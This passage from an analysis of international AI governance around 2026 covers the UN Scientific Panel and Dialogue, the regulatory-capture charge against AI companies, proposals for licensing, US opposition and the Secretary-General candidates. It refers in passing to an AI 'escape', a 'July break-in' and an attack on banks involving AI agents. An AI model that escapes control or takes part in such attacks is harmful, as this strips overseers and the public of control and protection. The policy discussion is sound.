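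Kenya and South Africa signed a text that mentions unequal access to the benefits of AI and calls for scientific capacity in every region. Those provisions probably made it easier for them to join. Developing countries can also use competition between the United States and China to get some of what they want. The United States offers its technology through exports, and Chinese developers give models away. Neither offer gives recipients a say in how companies build the next model, so countries that want one still have reason to defend the UN.

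### The companies and the charge of regulatory capture

Altman told the Council that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking regulatory capture, would probably have been skeptical, since an executive who asks governments for global standards could face the same accusation.

The charge is fairly plausible when it comes to writing the tests. AI companies know more about their models than governments do, so officials will rely on them for advice, and a company may recommend tests its own models pass. Governments could reduce this problem by having public institutes write the tests and keeping some questions secret.

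It is less convincing as a general explanation of the companies' requests. The law on outside evaluators that Amodei wants would also bind his own company. A notification system would have embarrassed OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 more than most of their smaller rivals. Delangue's requests fit his commercial interests quite well, because Hugging Face hosts open models and would gain if more people used them. But mandatory agent traces would have helped his staff respond in July and would help the next victim, whatever his motives are.

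Some campaigners think the companies asked for too little. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI work. In *Statement*, issued the day after the Council meeting, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to require a licence before companies develop or release the most dangerous systems, and to make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm. He also wanted countries to stop AI from improving itself and to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements.

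None of the international measures that Xinhua reported from the four guests would let a government keep a dangerous model from being built, as a licensing law would. Testing standards would only help it judge how dangerous the model is. The companies would be much easier to believe if they also supported giving somebody the power to stop a model from being built.

Aguirre's proposals are also national, so they don't depend on the UN. They could suit countries that are tired of waiting for an agreement. But most of those countries have no frontier developer to license, and threatening to exclude a company from the market works best when the market is large.

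### What American opposition changed

The United States has no veto in the General Assembly and has not been able to block much there. The Scientific Panel exists even though the United States voted against it, and the Dialogue has met. American opposition also does not explain why these institutions are so weak. The advisory body chose a modest design and countries promised to create the Panel and the Dialogue in the same month of 2024, when Biden was president and the United States supported the UN's work. Even with that support, the UN did not produce a binding rule on frontier AI.

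American opposition probably mattered more after the July break-in, when many more governments wanted action. The Security Council could in theory have required every country to secure its AI tests. But diplomats rarely spend months on a resolution that they expect a permanent member to veto, so an American objection can stop a proposal before anybody writes it. The size of this effect is hard to judge because nobody can count the resolutions that were never drafted. A resolution might also have failed without the American objection, since Russia wanted national control and China might have objected to inspections.

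American opposition has probably helped to move work on AI out of the General Assembly. The leaders' appeal, Britain's G20 plan and the G7 scheme all developed outside it, and the United States and China dealt with each other directly. Some of this would have happened anyway, because countries often find it easier to start with a small group. Britain, for example, held its AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, when the US government was friendly to the UN.

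One advantage of moving to smaller talks is speed, since two governments can set up a hotline faster than 193 can agree on a definition. But separate talks could produce incompatible definitions of a serious incident. An American company might then have to report an escape to Brussels but not to Beijing, or the other way round, and countries outside the small groups might not be told at all.

The UN can still make binding agreements on related subjects. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the UN Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in 2025. The convention deals with crime in general rather than AI specifically, but once in force it could help police obtain electronic evidence from abroad, which investigators need after an attack like the one on South Korea's banks. The General Assembly also set up a permanent forum on cybersecurity in 2025. These arrangements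 could address part of the danger from AI agents without requiring the United States to accept a new authority over its developers.

### The choice of a new Secretary-General

The next Secretary-General will have to decide how much effort to put into Guterres's proposals. Four candidates took part in the first public dialogues in April 2026: Michelle Bachelet, Rafael Grossi, Rebeca Grynspan and Macky Sall. Their careers suggest they would approach AI differently.

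Bachelet, a former president of Chile, has the clearest record on restricting AI. In 2021, when she was the UN's human rights chief, her office recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. Hickok and colleagues note that her office also called for moratoriums on selling and using systems that pose a high risk to those rights. That position is stronger than the one Guterres has taken on frontier AI, though it mainly concerned uses such as surveillance rather than the escape of powerful models.

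Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has led the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Guterres mentioned in 2023 as one possible model. He knows how inspections work and how easily a government can obstruct them. That experience would help if states wanted to verify an AI agreement, but he would not necessarily press them to create an inspectorate.

Grynspan, a former vice-president of Costa Rica, has led the UN's trade and development agency. In 2025 the agency reported that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took no part in the main international efforts to govern AI. She might therefore put more weight on access and representation. Sall, a former president of Senegal, made a similar argument for representation when he campaigned for the African Union to get a seat in the G20.

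A candidate for Secretary-General who promised to build a global AI regulator would risk an American veto in the Security Council, but promising to leave AI alone would disappoint many of the countries that voted for the Scientific Panel. Because either promise carries a risk, it would be hard to tell from a cautious campaign what a candidate would do in office.

The new Secretary-General could not abolish the Panel or the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created them. But Guterres himself announced the child safety pledge and the scheme for disclosing environmental impact, so his successor could let them lapse without a vote.
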